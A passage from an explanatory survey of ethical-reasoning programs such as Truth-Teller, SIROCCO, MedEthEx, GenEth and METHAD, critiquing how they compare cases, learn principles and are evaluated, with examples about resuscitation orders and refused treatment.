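The principle therefore fits the treatment the Miami team gave better than it would have fitted CPR. Antibiotics and fluids did the patient little harm if he didn't want them, and they gave the doctors several hours to consult an ethicist while social workers looked for records. Had his heart stopped in the first ten minutes, the doctors would have had no similarly harmless way to wait. They could have attempted CPR and planned to withdraw treatment later, but that plan depends on learning something new. If no order had turned up in Florida and no relative had been found, they would have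 had only the same tattoo to go on the next morning, and the patient would have been on a ventilator.

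## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, programs that compare cases

In the 1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote two programs, neither for medicine, that compare moral cases in far more detail than five yes/no factors allow. Truth-Teller compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO takes an engineer's dilemma and looks for similar ones in the opinions of an ethics board at the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States. Neither program gives a verdict, but they are still the most direct attempts to put casuistry into a computer, and a program for resuscitation decisions would face most of the same difficulties.

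### Two dilemmas, rewritten for a program

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, started from a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. Someone with a moral problem lists the relevant principles, the options, and the ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each option, they then find a paradigm case in which it would be justifiable, and ask which paradigm their own case is closest to. Truth-Teller makes the kind of comparison needed for the last step, but a person has to choose the two cases it compares.

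In one example, Victor, a young lawyer with his own business, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a little league team, learns halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

The program can't read these stories, so somebody first has to rewrite each one as a diagram. The diagram has entries for the person deciding, the person who would hear the truth (Victor's client, or the league authority), anyone else the decision affects, and the relationships among them. It also contains the possible actions and the reasons for each. Truth-Teller has a list of about eighty relationships, grouped under broader types such as "high trust".

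| | Victor, the lawyer | Terry, the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to tell | The client has a right to information about what he is buying. The client has a right to know that his lawyer is inexperienced. Telling may spare the client some unknown future harm. Honesty may earn Victor goodwill. | Teams should follow the rules of the game. Honesty sets an example for the children. |
| Reasons to keep silent | Victor would make money. The work would improve his professional standing. | The team keeps a competitive advantage. Sammie avoids distress. |

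The program places each reason in a hierarchy under four general reasons that McLaren and Ashley took from the philosopher Sissela Bok: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. It also distinguishes principled reasons from unprincipled ones and altruistic reasons from selfish ones, and it rates how critical the consequences are.

Neither story mentions goodwill, professional standing or Sammie's feelings. Whoever drew the diagrams added them, so much of what Jonsen called morphology, or laying out the case, is finished before the program starts.

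### How Truth-Teller compares them

The program first aligns the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to certain information, and the teams that play against Terry's have a claim to a game that follows the rules. The program links these different reasons because both come under fairness. It also links the two men's reasons for silence, because both come under producing benefit. Only Terry's case involves setting an example for children, so the program marks that reason as a distinction.

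It then rates the strength of each reason. Victor is a lawyer whose client depends on him, so his reason to disclose his inexperience gets a high rating for trust and duty. Terry's reason to enforce the rules gets an average rating, because a coach has no such relationship with the players on other teams. The program treats one reason as stronger than another if it is more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of four qualities (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and behind on none. Victor's reason is ahead on trust and duty and level on the rest, so fairness counts for more in his case than in Terry's.

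Like the a fortiori rule, this definition needs no numerical weights but leaves some reasons unranked, for example when one involves more trust and another is more altruistic. Read literally, it can also make each of two reasons stronger than the other. Suppose a stranger could warn a diner about a fatal allergy, and a doctor could tell a long-standing patient about a small billing error. The stranger's reason is stronger because it is more critical, but the doctor's is stronger because it involves more trust and duty. Checking criticality first would fix this, but then a danger to life would outweigh any duty, however strong, and that moral position would need a defense.

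The program next selects what to emphasise. It has five types of comparison, and Victor's and Terry's dilemmas fall into the type for cases that share reasons on both sides. The program therefore starts with the similarities, then gives arguments in both directions. The output is several paragraphs of stiff but readable English. On the one hand, "one could argue that telling the truth is better supported in Victor's case", because of the trust between lawyer and client. On the other hand, the arguments for telling in Terry's case are that he would be setting an example for children and that his team would probably gain little from silence. Terry's reasons for telling are also all principled and unselfish, while Victor may be hoping for goodwill.

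The point about goodwill is a mistake. Victor's hope may lower our opinion of him, but it is another reason to tell the client and no reason to stay silent. A surgeon who admits an error partly because she fears a lawsuit has just as much reason to admit it as a surgeon who never thinks about lawsuits. The program's rule rates how pure the motives are, but the question was what Victor should do.

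Truth-Teller's output is quite different when it compares Victor's case with Josh's. Josh recognises a man from the newspaper as a murderer at large who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The man asks where the third one lives, and she is Josh's neighbour. The program prints that the consequences of Josh's decision are life-critical and that the dilemmas are difficult to compare. It lists the reasons in each case without ranking one man's above the other's. Flagging that two cases are hard to compare is useful, because a nearest-precedent program will measure the distance between any two cases, even if they have little in common.

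A version for resuscitation could compare the woman with a DNR order who choked on her lunch with the heart-failure patient whose order everyone would follow. It might print that both orders are a reason to withhold CPR, but a stronger one for the heart-failure patient, because she died of the illness the order was made for. It might add that only the choking woman has a reason for CPR, since clearing her airway could save her. The comparison wouldn't break the tie that counting differences gave between these precedents, but a doctor who read it would know what the disagreement was about.

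### Five ethicists grade the program

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The first experiment used twenty comparisons of randomly selected pairs, plus one written by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The graders knew the set was mixed, but not which texts or how many came from the program. They gave each text three marks from 1 to 10. In the second experiment they graded five more comparisons as a single set, each comparing Victor with someone else.

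| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Five by the program, all with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The better of the two human texts averaged 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 on the other two scales, so the weaker one must have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's twenty texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program makes mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as people's. They think the marks rose in the second experiment partly because seeing Victor's case five times made it easier to notice how the output changed with the context.

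The comparison with people is weak evidence, as they admit. It included only two human texts, and the people and the program did not write about the same pairs. One of the five graders was Strong, whose procedure had inspired the work. The graders also marked only the quality of the texts, and nobody tested whether reading one would help a person with a real dilemma decide better.

Several graders complained that the program's comparisons left out "what if" questions. A casuist would ask whether Victor still has to speak up if an experienced colleague checks his work, or if the client has already guessed. Jonsen's kinetics consists largely of such questions, and Truth-Teller cannot generate them because it treats the facts of every case as fixed.

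Graders also tended to question the abstract matches. One doubted that gaining professional status and making money belong together under producing benefit. McLaren and Ashley suggest that a more specific heading might help, or that people may look for exact matches when they think about moral problems. Either way, the program treats two reasons as similar because somebody placed them under the same heading. The hierarchy affects the result much as the weights did in the resuscitation example, but is harder to inspect.

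### SIROCCO and the meaning of a vague principle

SIROCCO finds the second case for the user. McLaren and Ashley (1999) describe it as a system that retrieves decided cases and sections of ethics codes to help engineers and students analyse new cases.

The cases come from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which the society says it set up in 1954 to explain how the engineers' code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven members, all licensed engineers appointed by the society's president. It has issued more than 650 opinions, which users can search by subject, keyword, year or section of the code.

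Such opinions are needed because codes contain instructions like "hold public safety paramount". An engineer can agree with that completely and still not know whether to report a hairline crack. *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (2000) explains the difficulty using two kinds of definition from logic. An intensional definition gives the conditions a thing must meet, such as that an even number is exactly divisible by two. An extensional definition points to instances. The paper argues that in some fields it is nearly impossible to define principles intensionally so that people can deduce answers from them. After studying hundreds of opinions, the researchers proposed that decision-makers had been defining their principles extensionally over time through the explanations they gave, a process the paper calls operationalization.

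Suppose the board once held that an engineer had to warn the authorities about a cracked boiler, although the factory's owner had told him to keep quiet. Suppose it also held that another engineer could respect a client's wish for silence about peeling paint. Neither opinion defines "public safety", but an engineer who finds a loose railing, and whose client wants him to keep quiet, can ask whether the railing is more like the boiler or the paint. The boiler opinion also shows the principle of public safety outweighing the engineer's duty of confidentiality to the owner. SIROCCO is meant to use such connections between principles and facts, and *Assessing Relevance* reports experimental evidence that a program can do so when it retrieves principles and past cases.

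The British guidance on DNACPR decisions also uses vague phrases, such as "reversible cause". The coroners' reports on patients who choked partly clarify what that phrase means. Bonita Cleary's coroner thought staff should have attempted CPR, so on that view a cause can count as reversible even when the odds are poor.

Definitions of this kind make it hard to see how the board could ever misapply a principle, since the board's own opinions give the principle its meaning. A casuist can answer this problem, because a paradigm case gets its authority from nearly everyone accepting its verdict, and people can stop accepting it. Opinions in a case base instead have authority because the board issued them. Some opinions in a record that goes back to the 1950s will be outdated, and a program that treats all opinions alike will keep recommending the outdated ones too.

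### Facts in order

To compare cases, SIROCCO needs their facts in a standard form. McLaren and Ashley designed a limited language in which a coder writes out a case as a chronology, setting down who did what and when. In ordinary English, the boiler case would look something like this:

1. The owner hires the engineer to inspect the boiler.
2. The engineer promises to keep his findings confidential.
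3. The engineer discovers a dangerous crack.
4. The owner tells the engineer to say nothing.

If the second and third events were swapped, the engineer would have made his promise already knowing about the danger, which is much worse. A list of yes/no factors would be the same in both versions. The sequence of events matters in resuscitation too. If a daughter confirms her father's order on Monday and he revokes it on Tuesday, the five-factor code would record a confirmation and a revocation, but not which came later.

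A detailed comparison with hundreds of chronologies takes a lot of computing, so SIROCCO searches in two stages. The first stage is quick and looks for cases that contain many of the same kinds of facts. The second takes the best candidates and tries to match their people and events, in order, with those of the new case. Suppose that in another case the owner discovered the crack and the engineer told him to keep quiet about it. That case has nearly all the same kinds of facts as the boiler case, so it would pass the first stage, but it would match poorly in the second because the people have swapped roles.

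An ordinary text search has no equivalent of the second stage. A search for "boiler" returns opinions about boilers, whether or not anyone hid anything, and misses the case of the bridge inspector whose client swore him to secrecy. The fair way to test SIROCCO's second stage is to give the program cases the board has already decided and check whether it finds the precedents and code sections the board relied on. Even a perfect score would show only agreement with the board, which may have overlooked a relevant precedent.

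### Why the programs leave the verdict to people

Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, notes that SIROCCO's designers meant it to assist human decisions, not to reach moral judgments on its own. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) lists obstacles that make this restraint sensible. Moral principles are too abstract for straightforward deduction. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and a programmer can hardly implement any of them without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. People also reason from widely varying premises, often tied to their religion.

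Showing the arguments without adding them up also makes errors easier to find. Truth-Teller's argument about Victor's goodwill is wrong, but a reader can see it and reject it. If the program had added up its arguments and printed "Terry has the stronger case", the error would have been hidden in the total, and few readers would have looked for it.

A program that leaves the verdict to people can still influence it through the cases it selects. If it shows an ethics committee three precedents for withholding treatment and none for giving it, the committee will probably lean towards withholding. People also need time to read the cases, which a committee may have but a nurse whose patient's heart has just stopped does not. The program would be most useful earlier, when a doctor and patient are writing the DNR order and could look at past cases of choking or surgery and say in advance what they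 want done.

### The work of coding each case

Someone had to translate every case in either program into that program's vocabulary. The time this takes varies with the case and the coder, but at a guess of two hours per opinion, NSPE's 650 opinions would take 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. Changing the vocabulary later could mean coding every case again, just as adding a factor for tattoos meant adding an entry for every stored patient.

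Coding cases consistently is as big a worry as the time it takes. One coder may write that the owner "told" the engineer to keep quiet and another that he "asked" him to, and the program may retrieve different precedents for the two versions. McLaren and Ashley therefore built a web tool for entering cases in a reasonably uniform way, and tested how much small variations in a description affected the first stage of retrieval.

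Language models can now do some of the translating. Rauch is developing a successor called ProEthica, which draws on the same engineering opinions. It uses a language model to pick out nine types of component from the text of a case, including roles, obligations, events and constraints (Rauch and Weber, *ProEthica*, 2026). This could greatly reduce the hours of coding, but the model makes choices that a human coder used to make, so somebody still has to check them. In a 2025 paper, Rauch calls the results preliminary and gives no figures for accuracy. Healthcare was still a planned extension.

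Hospital cases would be harder to translate than engineering opinions. The NSPE board's published opinions already state the facts and name the sections of the code that apply. *Understanding Clinical Ethics Situations* describes how people in a hospital often express a moral problem vaguely, out of a feeling of unease, and the ethicist helps them make it explicit. A nurse may say only that something feels wrong about a patient's care. Before anyone can translate the case, the ethicist has to find out whether the nurse is worried about the patient's pain, the son who answers every question for his father, or an order that nobody has discussed with either of them.

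### Hospitals have no such board

SIROCCO depends on a national body that has published reasoned decisions under one code for seventy years. Other engineering records exist, such as the disciplinary complaints against engineers in Quebec that *Canary in the Mine* (2025) analyses, but disciplinary cases decide whether someone broke the rules, which is a narrower question than what that person should have done. Even with these records, professional ethics committees lack structured tools for comparing a new case with earlier decisions, according to Rauch and Weber.

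Hospital ethics committees are in a much worse position. They usually advise on one patient at a time, and their advice goes into that patient's confidential record. A few ethics services code their own consultations for teaching, which is a start, but this produces counts of how often issues come up rather than reasoned decisions. A committee could publish its cases with the names removed, but a seventy-year-old man with a particular lung disease, an unusual tattoo and no visitors would still be easy to recognise. Casuistry depends on such circumstances, so removing them too would leave little to compare.

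Publication wouldn't solve the problem of authority either. The NSPE board interprets one code for one profession, but a committee in Leeds has no authority to tell a hospital in Bristol what a DNACPR order covers. If the two disagreed, a program that held both opinions would contain conflicting precedents, with nobody to choose between them. Something like this happened after Kathleen Gregory's death, when the coroner and the medical centre published reasoned but incompatible views about CPR after choking.

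Courts and coroners publish reasons about medical decisions, and a British case base for resuscitation could begin with them. Medical journals add more cases, including both tattoo cases. But most of these cases are unusual. A coroner writes a report because something may have gone wrong, and a journal prints a case because doctors haven't seen one like it. Routine cases, like that of the woman with heart failure whose nurse read the order and rightly did nothing, don't get written up. A program that learned only from published cases would therefore have many disputed cases but very few paradigms.

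## MedEthEx and GenEth, principles learned from decided cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program that would give the verdict that Truth-Teller and SIROCCO leave to people. Their first attempt, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely it was. The program multiplied these estimates, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. Because this method can favour killing one person to save five, the Andersons turned to prima facie duties. These duties come with no method for settling conflicts among them, which is also the usual complaint about principlism.

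The Andersons proposed to derive the method from cases. They would collect cases on which ethicists agree, have a program find a principle that gives the agreed answer in every one, and apply that principle to new patients. A casuist goes back to the paradigm case for each new decision, but this scheme uses the cases only in training and relies on the principle afterwards.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried this on a single question with a program called MedEthEx. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. Should she accept the refusal as final, or try again to change the patient's mind? (Nobody proposes to treat him by force.)

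### Scoring a refusal

MedEthEx needs a score for each option on three duties. On non-maleficence, an option gets +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm to the patient and −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, with +1 and −1 for lesser harm and 0 for none. Beneficence is scored the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again to persuade the patient always gets −1. Accepting the patient's refusal gets +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't.

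A fully autonomous decision must meet three conditions. The patient must understand his situation and what will happen without treatment. External factors, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money, must not force his choice, and internal factors, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear, must not distort it.

Two patients refuse an antibiotic. Each has an infection that will probably kill him untreated, and the drug would almost certainly cure it. One refuses because of religious beliefs he has held for years. The other is frightened because a relative once died shortly after taking medicine.

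| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again (either patient) | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the religious patient's refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Accept the frightened patient's refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |

The program subtracts the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting. For the religious patient, the differences are −4 on harm, −4 on benefit and +3 on autonomy, so accepting is much worse on the first two and better on the third. For the frightened patient, the differences are −4, −4 and +2.

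The bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist supplied the right answers. In their view, the worker should accept the religious patient's refusal, because a competent adult has the right to decide what happens to his body, but should try again to persuade the frightened patient. A one-point difference on the autonomy scale therefore has to reverse the decision.

### Learning the rule from four cases

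The question allows only 18 cases, because the harm at stake and the benefit each have three levels and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of them, including the case of the religious patient. In the second, a patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. In the third, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, fairly free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. In the fourth, a man refuses simple surgery for a large harmless growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses because he is resigned to being an outcast, and his doctor thinks he is depressed.

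| Training case | Right option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| False rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Denial of cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial growth | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Each row gives the right option's scores minus the wrong option's.

The program learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It needs positive examples, in which one option really is better than the other, and negative examples, in which it isn't. The four cases supply both, since swapping the options turns every positive example into a negative one. If accepting is right for the religious patient at (−4, −4, 3), then trying again is wrong for him at (4, 4, −3). The search goes like this:

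1. Start with a clause that lets everything through, by requiring each difference to be at least −4, the lowest possible value.
2. Choose a positive example that the clause must keep, such as the false rumours, (0, −2, 2).
3. Raise the minimum values just far enough to shut out the negative examples. The cancer case with its options swapped, (−2, −2, 2), differs from the rumours case only on non-maleficence, so that minimum has to rise to −1. The swapped facial growth, (0, −4, 2), forces the minimum for beneficence up to −3. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 removes the other two.
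4. If some positive example is still uncovered, write another clause for it and join the two with "or".
5. Stop when the clauses cover every positive example and no negative one.

Working through these steps by hand gives exactly the rule that the program learned. With N, B and A for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and Δ for the first option's score minus the second's, the first option is better if

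(ΔN ≥ −4 ∧ ΔB ≥ −4 ∧ ΔA ≥ 3)
∨ (ΔN ≥ −1 ∧ ΔB ≥ −3 ∧ ΔA ≥ −1)
∨ (ΔN ≥ 1 ∧ ΔB ≥ −4 ∧ ΔA ≥ −2)
∨ (ΔN ≥ −4 ∧ ΔB ≥ 3 ∧ ΔA ≥ −2).

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words, the worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Otherwise she should accept it.

The frightened patient wasn't among the training cases. For him, trying again minus accepting gives (4, 4, −2), which satisfies the clause that requires ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2. The reverse subtraction gives (−4, −4, 2), which satisfies none of the four clauses, so the worker should try again.

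Most of the generalisation from four cases to 18 is the a fortiori reasoning that Horty formalised for precedents. If a worker must accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she must also accept one with less at stake, and that alone settles eight more cases. Twelve of the fourteen unseen cases follow from the four precedents in this way. In the other two, the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's life, as when a woman turns down a tetanus injection because of a false story she read.

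Under the learned rule, the worker should try again with this woman. That is surely right, but the four training cases don't establish it, because none involves harm alone. The cancer patient stood to suffer harm and lose a benefit, and the case of the false rumours shows only that a modest loss of benefit isn't enough by itself to justify trying again. The program dropped beneficence from the clause about harm because no negative example required keeping it, so the word "any" in the principle is partly a guess. Anderson and colleagues call some of this generalising speculative and would revise the rule if ethicists produced a counterexample.

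The same four cases explain why the program learns logical clauses rather than weights. Suppose each duty had a fixed positive weight n, b or a. The religious patient's case requires 3a > 4(n + b), so autonomy must outweigh the other two duties together by more than a third. The cancer patient's case requires 2(n + b) > 2a, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together, and no set of weights can satisfy both conditions.

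### One point of autonomy

The rule is clear, but it leaves the hardest judgment to whoever enters the scores. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) ask whether the religious patient is free of outside pressure, since a religious leader may be influencing him. If the worker thinks he is under such pressure, she enters +1 instead of +2. His scores then match the frightened patient's, so MedEthEx recommends that she try again. MedEthEx asks the user questions to help her choose the scores, but no question can make the distinction between conviction and pressure clearer.

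Pain is an even harder example because it counts as an internal constraint. A dying woman who refuses a treatment because she can't bear any more would never count as fully autonomous. If the treatment could prevent some harm, the rule would require her doctor to challenge the refusal. He would have to challenge it again the next day, because the scores don't include whether he has already tried.

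### GenEth and other domains

MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed scale. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that begins with neither. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, rates how strongly each is present, and says which of two actions is right. The program infers duties to maximise some features and minimise others, then learns a principle by raising minimum values as before. It also records which cases support each clause of the principle, so a user who doubts a verdict can look up the precedents.

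The program also checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical entries but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. The cases of the two men with DNR tattoos would trigger this check.

The Andersons tried GenEth on four kinds of decision: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car from its driver. They work through the car example. In one case the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not take over. In another he drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and it should. In a third the driver is speeding to a hospital, and this case led the ethicist to add two features, the speed limit and harm to people. After six cases the program had five features and a principle of five clauses.

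That principle fits all six cases but has a serious fault. One clause counts an action as better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and another counts an action as better if it does more to prevent harm to people, each regardless of anything else. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving out of its lane. The principle then implies both that swerving is better than staying in the lane and that staying is better than swerving. None of the six cases set those two duties against each other in this way, so the program never had to rank them. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases can't cover all the ways such duties interact. A seventh case about a pedestrian would probably fix this fault, but someone has to notice it first, and a mistake here could kill someone.

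To test the learned principles, the Andersons gave 28 multiple-choice questions from the four domains to five ethicists and compared their answers with the program's. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17.

Those figures overstate the program's success. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, about 85%, and one of them disagreed on seven of the 28 questions. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so the program already had the approved answers. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the project's judgments, but only the remaining eleven or so questions test whether the principle extends to new cases.

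In this small test, the ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the problem MedEthEx addresses, and less about rescue robots and cars. The Andersons remark that an autonomous system is unlikely to work in such a sensitive area anyway. But MedEthEx's designers had chosen medical ethics partly because they thought its experts agreed more than experts in other areas.

### Do cases need principles?

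A program could also learn from cases without stating a principle. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network, which learns by adjusting numerical connections until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. His examples were short descriptions of killing and letting die, with different motives and consequences, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. After training, the network gave plausible answers for cases it hadn't seen.

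The network had trouble revising its classifications. Suppose a doctor thinks it acceptable to withhold CPR from a patient with a DNR order who chokes, but unacceptable to withhold it from a similar patient whose breathing tube is blocked. If a colleague asks what the difference is and she can't find one that matters, she has to reclassify one of the cases, and to do that she needs to say which features count and why. The network can't reassess its training labels, so someone else has to correct them and retrain it. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) states in its abstract that a network on its own cannot explicitly represent reasons or offer them to anyone.

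Pontier and Hoorn report that Guarini concluded casuistry alone is not enough, and *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, repeats the conclusion. The Andersons agree with it. The conclusion is a fair judgment of Guarini's network, but Jonsen's casuist isn't much like that network. She has maxims as well as cases, and when challenged she can point to the circumstance that made the difference. The network shows that sorting cases by resemblance isn't enough, but Jonsen never claimed that it was. Guarini himself left room for a program in which a separate process would reason from precedents, using the similarities the network finds between cases.

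Moral particularists also object. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, denies that there are any general moral principles, a view that Marrone (2021) explains and then criticises in *A particularistic moral mind*. Particularists hold that whether a feature of a case counts for or against an action depends on the other features present, and that no finite rule can list all the combinations. The fact that a treatment would prolong a patient's life is usually a reason to give it, but it may be a reason not to give it to a man who dreads a long death.

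MedEthEx can't represent such a reversal. Every clause in its rule sets minimum values, so a higher score on a duty can help an option but never count against it. A defender of principles would reply that a longer life doesn't benefit the man who dreads it, and that the worker should therefore score beneficence differently for him. That reply saves the rule, but it moves the interaction between the reasons from the rule to the worker's scoring, which is where the particularist said it had to happen. If every difficult case is settled by how the worker scores the duties, the rule contributes little to the decision.

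Ethicists could test this disagreement by continuing to enter new cases into GenEth. If particularists are right, they should keep having to add features, whereas the list of features should level off if the Andersons are right. In the driving example, the last three cases needed no new features, only wider scales. But all six cases came from people who wanted a principle, and six are far too few to settle the disagreement.

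Guarini takes a position between the two. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises doubts about whether Dancy can explain how one case can be more similar to a precedent than another, and about his hope that neural networks would support particularism. It explores an alternative: a set of standards short enough for people to survey, each naming something that contributes to a judgment. One such standard would be "A patient's refusal counts in favour of withholding", which doesn't determine which consideration prevails when the patient has choked. MedEthEx's rule does determine this, so an argument for modest standards of this kind doesn't support all of what the Andersons want.

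### Hybrids, and six matching answers

Pontier and Hoorn tried to combine bottom-up learning with top-down duties. Their program represents the duties as goals in a small network, with weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. It multiplies each option's scores by the weights, adds the results and chooses the option with the higher total. They ran it on six dilemmas that Buchanan and Brock had analysed, and it gave the approved answer every time.

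Four of the six cases were MedEthEx's training cases with every score halved. As the arithmetic above showed, no weights can fit all four, and the program at first failed on the religious patient. It scored trying again at 0.76 and accepting at about −0.3. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any option that fully respects autonomy. For the man with the facial growth, the scores were close, at 0.04 for trying again and −0.04 for accepting, and a beneficence weight below 0.5 would have reversed the answer. Pontier and Hoorn had also based their ranking of the duties on the Andersons' learned principle, which came from the same four cases.

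Simon van Rysewyk's hybrid combines case-based reasoning with rule-utilitarianism and prima facie duties, and its output reportedly matched the actions of medical professionals in six clinical simulations. If these are the same six dilemmas, which seems likely, the output was compared with two philosophers' judgments of what a health worker ought to do, not with observations of clinicians at work.

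Six matches of this kind show that a program can reproduce six verdicts, which a plain weighted sum can't do. They are very little evidence that it would be right about a seventh patient, because the designers knew the six answers while they were building it. Even six new cases chosen at random would be weak evidence, because a program that is right only 61% of the time would get all six right about once in twenty attempts.

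Pontier and colleagues concede that matching known cases in a simulation confirms a program's logic but does not show that it has any empirical value. Their later version also treats autonomy less crudely, multiplying a score for freedom from interference by a score for the ability to choose. The ability score is the product of scores for information, cognitive functioning and reflection, so a patient with no accurate information scores zero for autonomy, however free he is from pressure. The worker still has to judge each factor the formula specifies.

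### Ethicists' intuitions as training data

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think that all such training is misguided because it relies on intuitions. An intuition isn't an argument, so a program that reproduces ethicists' intuitions gives us no reason to believe its answers are right. In experiments, people's moral intuitions have also shifted with irrelevant details of the situation. Hooker and Kim add that professional ethicists do no better than other people, but their evidence is indirect because, as they admit in a footnote, the review they cite is about whether ethicists live by their beliefs, not about their intuitions.

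The Andersons had already defended their choice of experts in 2011, arguing that people who have thought long and deeply about ethics acquire real expertise. That seems a fair reason to ask ethicists rather than passers-by, but their agreement is still not a justification. A better defence is that anyone can read the learned principle and ask whether a slight risk of harm really justifies pressing a patient who has said no. If it doesn't, the principle or one of the cases has to change. Anderson and colleagues take this back-and-forth from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. It gives reasons a place in the process, provided that somebody actually makes the revisions.

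The Andersons hold that a machine shouldn't decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that it may have to, since not choosing is also a choice. The Andersons' position works for an adviser like MedEthEx, because the health worker can take over and has time to think. It works less well when a patient's heart has stopped, because if the program declines to advise, the staff will follow their default, which is usually CPR.

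Hooker and Kim also object to putting a number on autonomy. Suppose a company has a manager wrongly imprisoned for fraud in order to raise its share price, and ten thousand shareholders gain one point each. To condemn this, they argue, the Andersons' program would have to score the wrong done to her at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This would be a good objection to Pontier and Hoorn's program, which adds up scores. MedEthEx doesn't. Once the difference in autonomy reaches 3, its rule accepts any amount of harm or lost benefit on the other side. (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, also describe MedEthEx as a weighted sum, but the published rule has no weights in it.)

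Hooker and Kim would derive rules from the requirements for coherent reasons instead of from intuitions. In their view, an action is wrong if the reasons for it would no longer justify it once everyone with those reasons acted the same way, and it violates autonomy if it interferes with what someone else coherently plans to do. They apply this to one of the Andersons' examples, in which a patient declines a pill that would make him slightly more comfortable. The Andersons hold that the system shouldn't tell a supervisor. Hooker and Kim find that telling one wouldn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't stop him from doing anything he planned to do.

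Many patients would disagree, and many nurses might too. A man who refuses a pill may care a lot about who hears of it. Someone who trusts the theory over the case will conclude that his complaint isn't about autonomy. The alternative is to conclude that the definition of autonomy is too narrow. Hooker and Kim can't simply dismiss that alternative, because their argument about the manager also relies on a judgment about a case. It works only because nearly everyone already agrees that framing her is wrong, whatever the shareholders gain, and a casuist would call that a paradigm case.

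## METHAD, an adviser trained on clinical ethics cases

MedEthEx covered only whether to accept a competent patient's refusal. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), a program with a much wider scope, developed by ethicists and data-processing researchers at the Technical University of Munich. A user describes a patient and a proposed intervention, such as chemotherapy for a child or a ventilator for a dying man, and the program returns a number between 0 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly in favour). It can help only with ethical problems about giving or stopping treatment.

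### Common factors instead of precedents

The team considered casuistry and other approaches before choosing principlism. They chose it mainly because its principles supply factors that are common to every type of case and that a programmer can turn into numbers.

METHAD describes every case by the same questions, so a case about abortion can affect how much autonomy counts in a decision about resuscitation. This is an advantage when cases are scarce, and the team had only 69. A casuist deciding about a ventilator, by contrast, looks for other cases about ventilators or something close to them.

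After training, METHAD keeps only a set of weights and not the cases, so a doctor who doubts its advice can't look up the most similar case and argue about the differences. GenEth at least recorded which cases supported each clause of its principle. Meier and colleagues accept that casuistry or another approach will suit some problems better, but they think a program that combines the approaches isn't yet feasible.

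### Twenty answers

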